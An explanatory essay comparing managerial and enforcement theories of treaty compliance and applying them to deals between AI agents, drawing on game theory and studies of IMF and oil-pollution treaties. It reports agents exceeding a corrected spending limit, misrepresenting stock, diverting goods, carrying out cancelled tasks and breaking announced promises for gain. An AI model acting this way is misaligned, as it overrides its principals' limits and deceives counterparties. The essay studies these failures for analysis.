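# Managerial and enforcement theories of compliance applied to agreements among AI agents

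## Agreements between AI agents and what compliance means

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model joined to software tools, that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies and individuals have begun to let such agents negotiate and close deals with each other, which raises the question of what makes the agents keep those deals. Scholars of international law and politics have long debated the same question about treaties. According to the enforcement theory, parties comply with demanding agreements only if the punishment for breach is enough to make it unprofitable. The managerial theory is that most breaches are involuntary, and that transparency, practical help and dispute processes reduce them better than punishment does.

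*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical purchase of server hardware in an online marketplace. The buyer's agent has authority to spend up to $20,000. Over a few days it negotiates quantity, price and delivery with a seller's agent. Partway through, someone at the buying company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it commits the company to more than the corrected limit. The company cannot undo the deal by itself. It has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed, and the seller may already have set stock aside.

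The same sale could fail in plenty of other ways:

- The agents read "deadline" differently. For the seller's agent it is the day the servers leave the warehouse, and for the buyer's agent the day they arrive.
- The seller's agent claims to have stock that it does not have.
- A second buyer offers more, and the seller's agent sends the servers there.
- The seller's agent promises a progress report on Thursday, but nothing in its software will start it running again on Thursday. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give such promises the name in their title.
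- The buyer calls the order off, the seller's agent acknowledges this, and then it ships the servers anyway. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, saw smaller language models do much the same in simulated office chats: the models confirmed a cancellation and carried out the cancelled task a few turns later.

AI agents already make real deals, though mostly with people closely involved. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment of December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude model traded for a week on behalf of its San Francisco employees and struck 186 deals. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, so the experiment tested the agents' bargaining but hardly tested their reliability. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's software agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and that as of August 2026 people still negotiated for the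 suppliers. By November, companies could give an agent a budget and rules and let it buy software on Amazon's cloud marketplace, as Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. A cross-border deal between a Russian and an Indian agent was reported the same month, and Osipov (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, described it as the first of its kind in Russia.

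### Agents, principals and commitments

Reid and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that run a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. The person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts is its *principal*. The server sale involves two agents and two principals, and it is the principals who will pay, receive the goods and appear in any court case.

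Computer scientists had precisely defined promises between software agents well before language models existed. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that debtor x promises creditor y that condition p will become true. Both agents belong to a group G, whose norms apply to them and which adjudicates their disputes. Singh left out time for simplicity. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) includes it. There, a commitment can depend on a triggering condition, and the time interval for that condition comes before the interval for the promised act.

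Following Singh's paper and a later one by Fornara and Colombetti (2004), Tang and colleagues write a commitment as a six-part tuple, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ frees the debtor. Suppose the seller's agent promises to deliver within ten days of payment. Then x is the seller's agent, y is the buyer's agent, φ is payment, α is delivery, δ is the ten days, and ρ is a message from the buyer's side that it no longer wants the servers. The buyer's agent is the debtor in a second commitment, to pay.

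A commitment also has a life cycle.

| Event | What brings it about | In the server sale |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The debtor promises, or accepts a request | The seller's agent accepts the order |
| Discharge | The promised result comes about in time | The servers arrive on day eight |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The buyer's agent says it no longer needs them |
| Cancellation | The debtor withdraws | The seller's agent pulls out before payment |
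| Violation | The window closes without the promised result | Day ten passes and no servers have come |

A request only creates the chance to accept it, since, as Fornara and Colombetti put it, "one cannot directly commit somebody else". The accounts differ on cancellation. Singh allows the debtor to cancel, subject to the policies of the group. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel an existing commitment, so their "cancel" corresponds to Singh's "release", and a debtor who walks away violates the commitment. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives a later version of the life cycle, in which the outcome depends on when the debtor cancels. Cancelling while the condition is still open ends the commitment without violation, but cancelling after the condition has come true violates it. This matches ordinary commercial sense, in which a seller who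 backs out is in breach only if the buyer has already paid.

Singh also required an objective test of whether a commitment has been discharged. The servers' arrival, for example, does not depend on what the two agents believe, but in practice someone has to check it. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a version of the life cycle for current language-model agents. The agent that assigned a task checks evidence of the result against an agreed criterion before it closes the commitment. Teams using this mechanism outscored teams organised in other ways by up to 18.7 points on task performance. But every agent in those teams worked towards one shared mission, and none stood to gain by letting another down.

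### Why a promise alone does not change the incentives

Agents that work for different firms often stand to gain by not cooperating. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all are better off if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

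| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players defect, each gets a payoff of 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. So if both cooperate, each gets 2, and if only one does, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A player always gets exactly 1 more by defecting, with 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Game theorists call such an option strictly dominant. In the server sale, cooperation might mean that the seller sends machines of the agreed quality and the buyer pays in full and on time. When Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play this game and three other dilemmas a single time, with selfish goals and no mechanism to support cooperation, the models defected throughout.

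If both players first announce that they will cooperate, the payoffs in the table stay the same, because they depend only on what the players do. Messages like these, which bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, are called *cheap talk*. (Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent's misstatements about its bargaining position.) *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the incentive to break a promise as the best payoff a player could get if everyone else did as they announced, minus its payoff from keeping its own promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, after both players announce cooperation, that incentive is 3 − 2 = 1, the same as it was before the announcements. Language models seem to respond to this kind of incentive, since they broke their announced promises in 56.6% of the scenarios that Shi and colleagues ran with other games.

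The prisoner's dilemma is a harsh model of trade, because both sides are tempted to cheat and neither can wait to see what the other does. A buyer who pays in advance is closer to the investor in the trust game, another of the *CoopEval* dilemmas. If the investor invests and the partner shares the returns, both get 10. If the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back, it gets 6 against a partner who would have shared and 4 against one who would not. The investor therefore prefers to invest with a partner who will share, and it holds back only because it expects to lose the money. A promise it had good reason to believe would be enough to make it invest. The partner's cheap talk gives no such reason, since the partner gains 10 by breaking its word. For the promise to be credible, either something besides the words has to change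 the payoffs, or the partner's training or instructions have to dispose it to keep its word even when that lowers its payoff.

### Compliance, effectiveness and breach

*Compliance* is conduct that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. A seller's agent that delivers on time by luck complies as fully as one that delivers on time to avoid a penalty.

*Effectiveness*, as distinct from compliance, is the difference an agreement makes to what the parties do and to the problem they wanted to solve. A seller who always ships within a week can promise to ship within a month and comply perfectly, but the promise changes nothing. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma could agree to defect, comply fully and collect 1 each. An agreement can also be effective when a party breaches it. A seller who usually takes ten days might promise to deliver in five and take six, which is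 a breach, but the buyer still gets the servers four days sooner than it otherwise would have. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is good unless we know how much it required.

Breaches also differ in their causes. Singh remarked that agents sometimes "cannot or would not" act on their commitments, and this distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. In a *deliberate breach*, an agent that could have kept an agreement breaks it because it benefits from doing so, as when the seller's agent diverts the servers to a higher bidder. An *involuntary breach* results from inability, error, misunderstanding or changed circumstances, as with the two readings of "deadline" or the report that no software will ever send.

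These can look identical to the buyer, since in each case something promised has failed to arrive. Sometimes the seller's set-up shows which case it is. Tang and colleagues point out that you can tell whether an agent was able to keep a promise when it made it by checking its tools and whether it will run again. This settles only the clearest cases. An agent that takes more orders than its warehouse can fill is harder to classify, because it could have kept any one of its promises but not all of them.

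The distinction is even less clear when an agent acts for a principal. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a principal intends and how the agent interprets its instructions while it runs. A company may want to deal fairly, tell its agent to get the best price, and find that the agent has broken a promise to get it. The breach was deliberate on the agent's part, since it could have kept the promise, but the company did not intend it. A fine might lead the company to write better instructions, but telling the company about the breach might do the same.

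The best remedy for broken agreements between AI agents may depend on why the agents break them. If they mostly do so because they benefit, the natural remedies are to make breach less rewarding or prevent it. If they mostly forget or misread the terms, or promise what they cannot do, a penalty will change little, and the money would be better spent on clearer terms and better tools.

### How AI agents differ from states

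The two theories were developed around states. A state has a territory, a name it cannot easily abandon, archives that outlast its governments, and property that other states can freeze. An AI agent may have none of these. Its operator can run many instances of it from one specification, or bring it back under a new identifier after it has cheated someone. A single party can also pose as many independent ones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Any remedy that depends on a record of who broke an agreement therefore needs some way to tie the agent to a lasting identity.

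The agent's own memory is also unreliable. Many agents run only when a user writes to them, and some keep no record between sessions, so the instance that has to keep a promise may have no record that another instance made it.

Agents also own nothing, so a fine on the seller's agent is paid by the seller. The 3 points that a model gets for defecting in a laboratory game are only a number in its prompt, and they affect its behaviour only as far as its instructions and training make it pursue them. Threats and compensation therefore have to be directed at the principal, who can rewrite the agent's instructions, withdraw its authority or switch it off. States are somewhat similar, because governments answer to legislatures and voters, but voters cannot change a foreign minister's behaviour as quickly or directly as a principal can change an agent's.

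Some of the differences between AI agents and states make compliance easier to secure. An operator can test an agent before it promises anything, list its tools and put it through the same negotiation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a state. But instances of one specification share its defects, so if one misreads a deadline, thousands of others may misread it on the same day.

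## The managerial theory and the enforcement theory

The best-known managerial theorists are Abram Chayes, once the US State Department's legal adviser, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force. They wanted to improve compliance with treaties on security, trade and the environment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. Iraq, for example, had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but had invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no statistical method for weighing these facts against each other. Whether states generally keep their treaties or keep them only when it serves their interests is therefore a matter of assumption. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally keep them, because they find this assumption more useful. Someone who thinks that states act only out of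 self-interest will try to change their incentives, usually with military or economic sanctions, and will neglect the methods that officials use most of the time.

### Why states might tend to comply

Part of their case is *efficiency*. Analysing a decision takes time and staff, and governments are short of both. Reassessing every week whether each treaty is still worth keeping would be wasteful, so officials follow the existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. Large bureaucracies also run on rules. An official who dislikes a treaty will usually argue about what it means, because arguing for open violation is much harder.

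*Interests* also favour compliance, since states choose what they sign. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the US position and nine other federal bodies cleared it. Negotiations with other governments then change the text, and sometimes change how a government sees its interests. A treaty produced this way should suit its parties fairly well. Chayes and Chayes suspect that if many parties break it anyway, the original bargain did not reflect their interests.

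The last factor is *norms*. States accept that treaties bind them, and Chayes and Chayes find the strongest evidence of this in the care governments take over the wording. They also imagine the Soviet Union building a ballistic missile defence system. If no treaty had forbidden this, the United States would have responded with a suitable military or political move, but because one did, the breach would have provoked broad hostility and damaged cooperation for a long time.

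Chayes and Chayes do not claim that these considerations secure compliance in any particular case.

### Breach without bad intent

In their view, states seldom flout a treaty deliberately, and most apparent breaches have other sources.

One is *ambiguity*. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and sometimes they cover up a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Some treaties are much more detailed than others. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests ran to two or three pages, while the START treaty on strategic weapons is the size of a telephone book. Adding detail helps only partly, because precise rules create loopholes and a very complex set of rules may make sense only to a few experts.

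States also run into *limits of capacity*. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is much harder. The emissions come from power stations and cars, and the government has to pass laws, hire inspectors and find money to reduce them. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

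*Time* is another factor. Big economic and social changes take years, so a state that is moving toward compliance can look like a violator if it is judged at a single moment. Conditions also change after the parties sign.

The server sale involves ambiguity (the two readings of "deadline"), incapacity (the report that no software will send), and change (the corrected spending limit).

As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes treat these sources of breach as defences. If the other parties accept the excuse, there was, strictly speaking, no violation. They also don't expect perfect compliance. Drivers on US interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the police seem comfortable with that. A treaty likewise needs only as much compliance as its parties find acceptable, which they decide politically. They require more when the stakes are higher or when one more violation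 might make the treaty collapse.

### Managerial remedies and the case against sanctions

Under the managerial theory, the remedies are therefore better dispute procedures to deal with ambiguity, technical and financial help to deal with incapacity, and transparency. Transparency lets each party see what the others are doing, which should gradually bring national policies closer to what the treaty requires.

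Chayes and Chayes see these remedies as parts of a process they call jawboning. The other parties ask a state to explain an apparent breach and examine its explanation, often in public. They clarify the rule if it was unclear and help the state if it lacked the means to comply. Eventually the state has no excuses left and must either comply or openly defy its obligations, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. Jawboning therefore also helps show which breaches are deliberate, since the honest failures are resolved during the process.

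Sanctions, by contrast, are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, an argument Chayes and Chayes developed in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Treaties rarely give anyone the power to impose sanctions, and states rarely use the power when they have it. The states that impose sanctions bear part of the cost, and usually only a great power can lead the effort. Sanctions are therefore sporadic and uneven, and they work best against weak countries, which makes them hard to defend as a legitimate way of upholding the law. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, quotes the book's verdict that coercive enforcement is "as misguided as it is costly". Chayes and Chayes consider it misguided because it treats people who could not comply, or did not understand what counted as compliance, as if they had chosen to cheat. They still allow for sanctions in egregious cases.

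### What good compliance figures may hide

The main reply appeared three years after *On Compliance*. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply and do so with little enforcement, but they deny that this shows enforcement is unimportant.

They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A music teacher complains that cuts to music teaching will ruin the orchestras, so a school board member who supported the cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Both sets of orchestras make very few, although hers have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, Haydn instead of Mahler, and a count of wrong notes would not show it.

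States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states will keep any agreement without enforcement, or only that they avoid agreements that would need it. Because of this selection problem, more data on compliance rates will not settle which explanation is right.

Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A seller who normally takes ten days to deliver makes a shallow promise by promising delivery in nine and a deeper one by promising it in five. No one can directly observe what a party would have done otherwise, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from what the party was doing when it signed, or from the trend before then. They admit that both estimates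 are crude.

Parties gain little by breaking a shallow agreement, so it needs little enforcement. They think most treaties that restrict harmful behaviour, such as high tariffs or arms build-ups, are shallow. Further progress would need agreements that are much more tempting to break, and they see hardly any evidence that states can sustain those without better enforcement.

### How much punishment deters a breach

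Their argument relies on the theory of repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma every day. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 3. They agree to cooperate. If either breaks the agreement, both defect for the next k rounds and then cooperate again.

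Whether this threat works depends on three quantities besides k:

- g is what an agent gains by breaking the agreement, here 3 − 2 = 1.
- l is what it loses in each punished round, here 2 − 1 = 1.
- d is the weight that it puts on each later round relative to the one before. With d = 0.8, a point tomorrow is worth 0.8 points today, and a point the day after is worth 0.64. An agent may put a low weight on later rounds because it is impatient or because it may never meet the other agent again.

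The punishment deters breach if

g ≤ l(d + d² + … + dᵏ).

One punished round reduces the violator's payoff by 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gained. Two rounds reduce it by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough to outweigh the gain. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 4, g becomes 2, and even three rounds are not enough.

| Punished rounds | Loss to the violator | Deters a gain of 1? | Deters a gain of 2? |
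|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.44 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.95 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Endless | 4.00 | Yes | Yes |

Even endless punishment reduces the breaching agent's payoff by only 4, because later rounds count for less and less. If an agent would gain more than 4 from a breach, the other agents cannot deter it by refusing to cooperate in future.

In this example, the temptation to breach rises but the benefits of cooperation stay the same. A deeper agreement usually brings larger benefits too, so the parties also have more to lose. If every payoff in the game doubled, g and l would both double and two punished rounds would still suffice, though the parties would lose twice as much in each. So deeper agreements need *longer* punishment only if the gain from breach grows faster than the benefit of cooperation.

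In Downs and colleagues' model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as agreements get deeper. Two countries have tariffs of 100% and can agree to lower them. Sustaining a 5% cut takes a threat of two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, which include a weight of 0.95 on each later period. That pattern is plausible for tariffs in general but needs checking for other kinds of agreement.

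Besides defection in return, Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998) lists fines, withheld loans and exclusion from other agreements as possible punishments. The violator's loss only has to match its gain, which may be much more than the victim lost. Suppose a second buyer offers $5,000 more for the servers, and the first buyer could replace them for an extra $1,000. If the seller has to pay $1,000 in compensation, the first buyer is no worse off, but the seller still gains $4,000 by breaking its promise.

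The condition above also assumes that the victim notices every breach. If it notices only 60% of them, the expected loss from two rounds of punishment falls from 1.44 to 0.86, and it takes a third round to deter a gain of 1. Better monitoring therefore allows milder punishment, but without any punishment the expected loss is zero however good the monitoring is.

### How the managerial theory can answer

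Chayes and Chayes had already considered some of these points in 1993. They knew that a treaty could achieve perfect compliance and still fail. Members of the whaling convention kept to its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000) explains in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that the quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Chayes and Chayes still thought compliance was a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since treaties usually require conduct that their drafters expect to help. Raustiala is more sceptical and warns that high compliance may even indicate low effectiveness.

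They also defended shallow agreements as a way to reach deeper ones. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperating on research and sharing information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbon consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by that date. The parties might never have reached the later agreements if they had insisted on strong penalties at the start. Downs and colleagues doubt that the Montreal Protocol was very deep, citing research suggesting that producers were ready to make the cuts anyway.

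Managerial theorists also argue that one breach need not set off many others. A group of states that benefits on balance from a treaty will keep complying even while others cheat. Chayes and Chayes expect collapse only when violations reach a critical mass or when a major party commits a particularly serious one. This argument is more persuasive for a treaty with a hundred members than for a sale between two agents, where the victim of a breach has no other partners whose compliance could offset the loss.

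Downs and colleagues also slightly misdescribe the managerial school. They present good compliance as one of its findings, but Chayes and Chayes explicitly call it an assumption. Showing that the supporting data are biased cannot refute an assumption. The selection problem still matters because Chayes and Chayes defend their assumption as a useful guide to improving compliance. If it works mainly for shallow agreements, it may be a poor guide to deep ones.

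The enforcement side also makes concessions. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if situations like the prisoner's dilemma are rare in international regulation, and that it is very hard to find out how common they are. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, because such changes can reduce the gain from breaking an agreement.

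### Where the theories conflict

Part of the dispute is about the word "enforcement". Lawyers tend to use it to mean formal penalties. Downs counts anything that lowers the expected net benefit of breach, including a damaged reputation. By that definition, jawboning is partly enforcement because it ends by threatening a state with disgrace. So is the hostility that would have met a Soviet missile defence. Chayes and Chayes object that if reputation counts, no one can show that a state ever complied for any reason except self-interest. The theories are easier to test with a narrower definition, in which a sanction is a loss that someone imposes on a party because it broke an agreement.

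The theories are compatible for many breaches because they concern different causes. If the seller's agent misread the deadline, it did not weigh the penalty for being late. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states cheat deliberately, and Downs accepts that some agreements need no enforcement. His examples are coordination games, such as choosing common rules for international bank transfers. The parties may prefer different rules, but once they settle on a set, none gains by departing from it. Two AI agents that agree on an invoice format are in much the same position.

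The two theories disagree mainly about deep agreements, which require more of their parties. Downs and colleagues expect deliberate breach to become more common as agreements get deeper, unless punishment increases too. On the managerial theory, deep agreements fail largely because they are more complicated and harder to carry out. Both theories predict more breaches of deep agreements, but the enforcement theory implies spending money on punishment, and the managerial theory implies spending it on making agreements easier to carry out.

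The two theories also differ on what counts as involuntary noncompliance. A government may lack the inspectors to enforce a fishing quota because it is poor, or because it has decided not to hire any. Ambiguity is just as hard to classify, since a party can exploit a vague term on purpose. Chayes and Chayes grant that in practice there is often "some of both". The same difficulty arises when a company's agent keeps missing deadlines because the company will not pay for a scheduling tool.

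The two theories also disagree about why transparency matters. Chayes and Chayes value it partly because a party that expects others to discover its breach expects to gain less from the breach, even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters almost entirely because of the reaction that follows.

Chayes and Chayes take the rarity of sanctions as evidence that sanctions are impractical. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders want sanctions to be weak because they expect to cheat occasionally. A leader knows that a domestic industry will one day offer strong political support in return for protection against imports, and so agrees to penalties that are high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when that day comes.

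Both theories work poorly for a party that does not care about the future of the relationship. Perez objects that persuasion works only on states that want to keep participating, and that when the stakes are high enough a state may leave or threaten to. The repeated-game condition has the same limit. If d is zero, the threat of future defection does not deter cheating, and deterrence requires a penalty the victim can impose at once, such as keeping a deposit. An AI agent that can cheat and return under a new identifier is close to this case.

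### Predictions for AI agents

Neither side wrote about AI agents, so what follows applies their theories to a case that they did not consider.

The managerial theory's reasons for expecting compliance apply to AI agents to varying degrees. A language model can reconsider a promise at every step for a fraction of a cent, so efficiency gives it less reason to follow a rule, unless its operator has written the promise into ordinary software. Agents that close a deal in minutes also skip the long consultations that fit treaties to their parties' interests. Norms may apply better, since developers can train models to keep their word, but how reliably models do so when they could gain by breaking it is an empirical question.

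Experiments have a major advantage over treaty research because the experimenter can assign the agreements. The agents then cannot choose easy promises, as states and orchestras can, which removes the selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe. In each row of this table, the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| The experimenter... | Enforcement theory predicts | Managerial theory predicts |
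|---|---|---|
| raises the gain from breach | Many more breaches | Slightly more breaches |
| adds a sanction larger than the gain | Far fewer breaches | Slightly fewer breaches |
| clarifies the terms | Little change if breach pays | Far fewer breaches |
| supplies missing tools, memory or reminders | Little change if breach pays | Far fewer breaches |
| lets others see breaches but not respond | Little change | Fewer breaches |
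| tells the agents that they will never meet again | Many more breaches | Little change |
| asks an agent to explain and correct its breach | It corrects the breach only if that pays | It usually corrects the breach |

These are differences of degree. The managerial theory allows for some deliberate breach, so one model that breaks a promise for a large reward does not refute it. Nor does one model that misreads a contract refute the enforcement theory.

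A test of depth has to separate temptation from difficulty. If the seller's agent promises fifty servers instead of five, it has more to gain by diverting them and more chances to make a mistake, so either theory could explain a rise in breaches. Raising the second buyer's offer while keeping the order the same would be more informative, because it changes only the temptation. The experimenter could instead hold the prices fixed and add steps to the delivery, which mostly changes the difficulty.

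The choice of task can also determine the result in advance. In a typical matrix game, the rules are clear, the agent can make either move, and the payoffs are in its prompt, so almost any breach will be deliberate. In a simulated office with no payoffs, almost any breach will be a mistake. Such experiments can show how agents respond to temptation or confusion, but only records of real deals can show how often agents encounter each.

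## What research on treaty compliance found

Researchers can't assign treaties to states at random, so they usually compare states that signed a treaty with states that did not. As Downs and colleagues had warned, the two groups also differ in other ways. Political scientists have debated this problem at length in studies of one rule in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international monetary system and lends to governments in difficulty.

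### Whether signing changes behaviour

Under Article VIII of that treaty, a government may not restrict payments for current transactions. If an importer owes money to a foreign supplier, for example, the government has to let it obtain the foreign currency. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting this rule, but once it accepts, it cannot reverse that decision. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting the rule and very rarely punishes a country for breaking it, so if acceptance changes behaviour, formal sanctions are probably not the reason.

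Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed 133 countries over three decades. With economic conditions and past policy held equal, a country that had accepted the rule against restricting payments had a 69% chance of restricting them in a given year, compared with 87% for a country that had not accepted it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

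Simmons attributes this to reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word, and a government that has just lifted restrictions on payments still has to convince them that it will. Two other results fit this explanation. Governments broke the rule more often when their neighbours were breaking it, which is when investors learn least about any one country from a breach. Governments with a good reputation for the rule of law at home broke it less often, though whether a country was a democracy made no difference.

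Countries with more competent bureaucracies broke the rule more often, which is hard to explain under the managerial theory. The reason is presumably that rationing foreign currency takes administrative skill. Skilled officials help a government keep a promise to act, such as cutting emissions, but they can also help it break a promise not to do something.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same data and found that future signatories changed their behaviour about four years before they signed, when the share of them that restricted payments dropped from 70% to 31%. From then on, after controls for economic conditions, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF usually urged countries to lift their restrictions before accepting the rule.

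A researcher can control for economic growth or trade, but not for something nobody has measured, such as a government's belief in open markets. Write a state's inclination to sign as z and its inclination to restrict payments as y:

z = a + u

y = b + e

The terms a and b stand for the influence of everything the researcher has measured, and u and e for the influence of everything else. A government that believes in open markets will be more inclined to sign (high u) and less inclined to impose restrictions (low e). An ordinary regression would count the effect of that belief as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein therefore estimated the correlation between u and e together with the effect of the treaty. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. After this correction, accepting the rule lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year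 after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on.

In von Stein's terms, the treaty mostly *screens*, meaning that joining is demanding enough to deter states that do not intend to comply. It does little to *constrain* states, or make them comply when they otherwise would not have. A treaty that only screens still helps investors identify reliable governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select governments that intend to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government may sign in good faith, later face a temptation it had not foreseen, and resist because it has staked its reputation on complying. They add that good behaviour before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments change their policies so that they can sign.

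Simmons and Hopkins also had statistical objections. Von Stein had changed several things at once, including how the model handles the time since a country's last restriction. They reran the new model with the correlation between u and e fixed at zero, which removes the correction for selection but nothing else. The results, in percentage points, hardly changed.

| Years since last restriction | Effect without the correction | Effect with the correction |
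|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Most of the disagreement between the two studies came from how they treated time. The effect collapses after the first year in both columns, so selection cannot explain the collapse. Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, a method called matching, and found an effect close to the original one.

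Matching can pair countries only on characteristics that someone has measured, but the dispute is about unmeasured ones, as Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*. Their model allows for unmeasured causes while assuming less about how these are distributed. They find both screening and constraint, though the constraining effect is smaller than Simmons first estimated and lasts much longer.

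A promise that nobody formally enforced probably changed what governments did, though the estimated size of the change depends heavily on the statistician's choices. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the argument between the two theories, because if governments complied for fear of losing investors, Downs would call that enforcement.

### Rules that others can check

Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil pollution at sea avoids part of the selection problem because the same industry faced two kinds of rule. Alter describes the study in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil stays in the tanks, and captains used to dump it in the sea because it took up room.

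The first rules limited what a ship could discharge and relied on a procedure called load-on-top, in which the crew lets the oily water settle, keeps the oil on board and loads the next cargo on top of it. This approach was cheap but failed because captains gained nothing by following the procedure, other states could hardly tell whether they had, and few governments wanted to police them.

Later rules required equipment instead. Segregated ballast tanks keep the sea water that steadies an empty ship separate from oil. Crude oil washing rinses the cargo tanks with oil rather than water, and the residue goes ashore with the cargo. Owners installed both, although they cost far more than load-on-top. An inspector could tell whether a ship complied just by looking at it. Important ports turned away ships without the equipment, insurers would not cover them, and oil companies would not hire uninsured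 ships.

Compliance with the equipment rules was better than their cost alone would predict. These rules also made violations easier to detect, since a missing ballast tank is visible in every port, while a captain could dump oil unseen. The penalty for a missing tank is the loss of the ship's business.

Both schools have cited this case as support. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) concludes that transparency was crucial, while Alter stresses the closed ports and the lost insurance. We cannot tell from this case which mattered more, because the equipment rules brought both at once. Ports could not have punished dumping that nobody could prove, and inspectors with no power to turn a ship away might have achieved little. The case does support rewriting an uncheckable rule before raising the penalty for breaking it, an approach that suits both theories.

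### War, alliances, trade and the environment

Enforcement theory fits the evidence best where states are most tempted to breach. Simmons's review describes a study of 148 international conflicts by Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, which found that states that had ratified the treaties protecting civilians were no less likely than other states to kill civilians intentionally. James Morrow found, however, that when both sides had ratified, each responded more consistently in kind to the other's violations, and that this reciprocity was associated with better compliance. In trade, Chad Bown found that governments were more willing to break the rules outright when the balance of economic power favoured them.

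Studies of environmental treaties give the managerial theory some support. Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson studied five such treaties and found that administrative and technical capacity was crucial to compliance. According to Crossen's *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (2003), they also found that states complied with these treaties about as well as Americans comply with American laws, or better. A large database of environmental agreements suggests that compliance tended to rise after obligations deepened, contrary to what Downs and colleagues would expect. However, the database relies on experts' ratings, and Simmons notes that outsiders cannot tell what evidence the experts used.

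Some states have also kept a promise when a great power threatened to punish them for it. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to agree never to surrender Americans to it, and threatened to withdraw military aid from those that refused. Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse anyway. Estonia, Costa Rica and Australia all cited their existing legal obligations. These refusals are hard to explain by material incentives alone, but the pattern was limited to a particular kind of state, and Botswana yielded to the American pressure.

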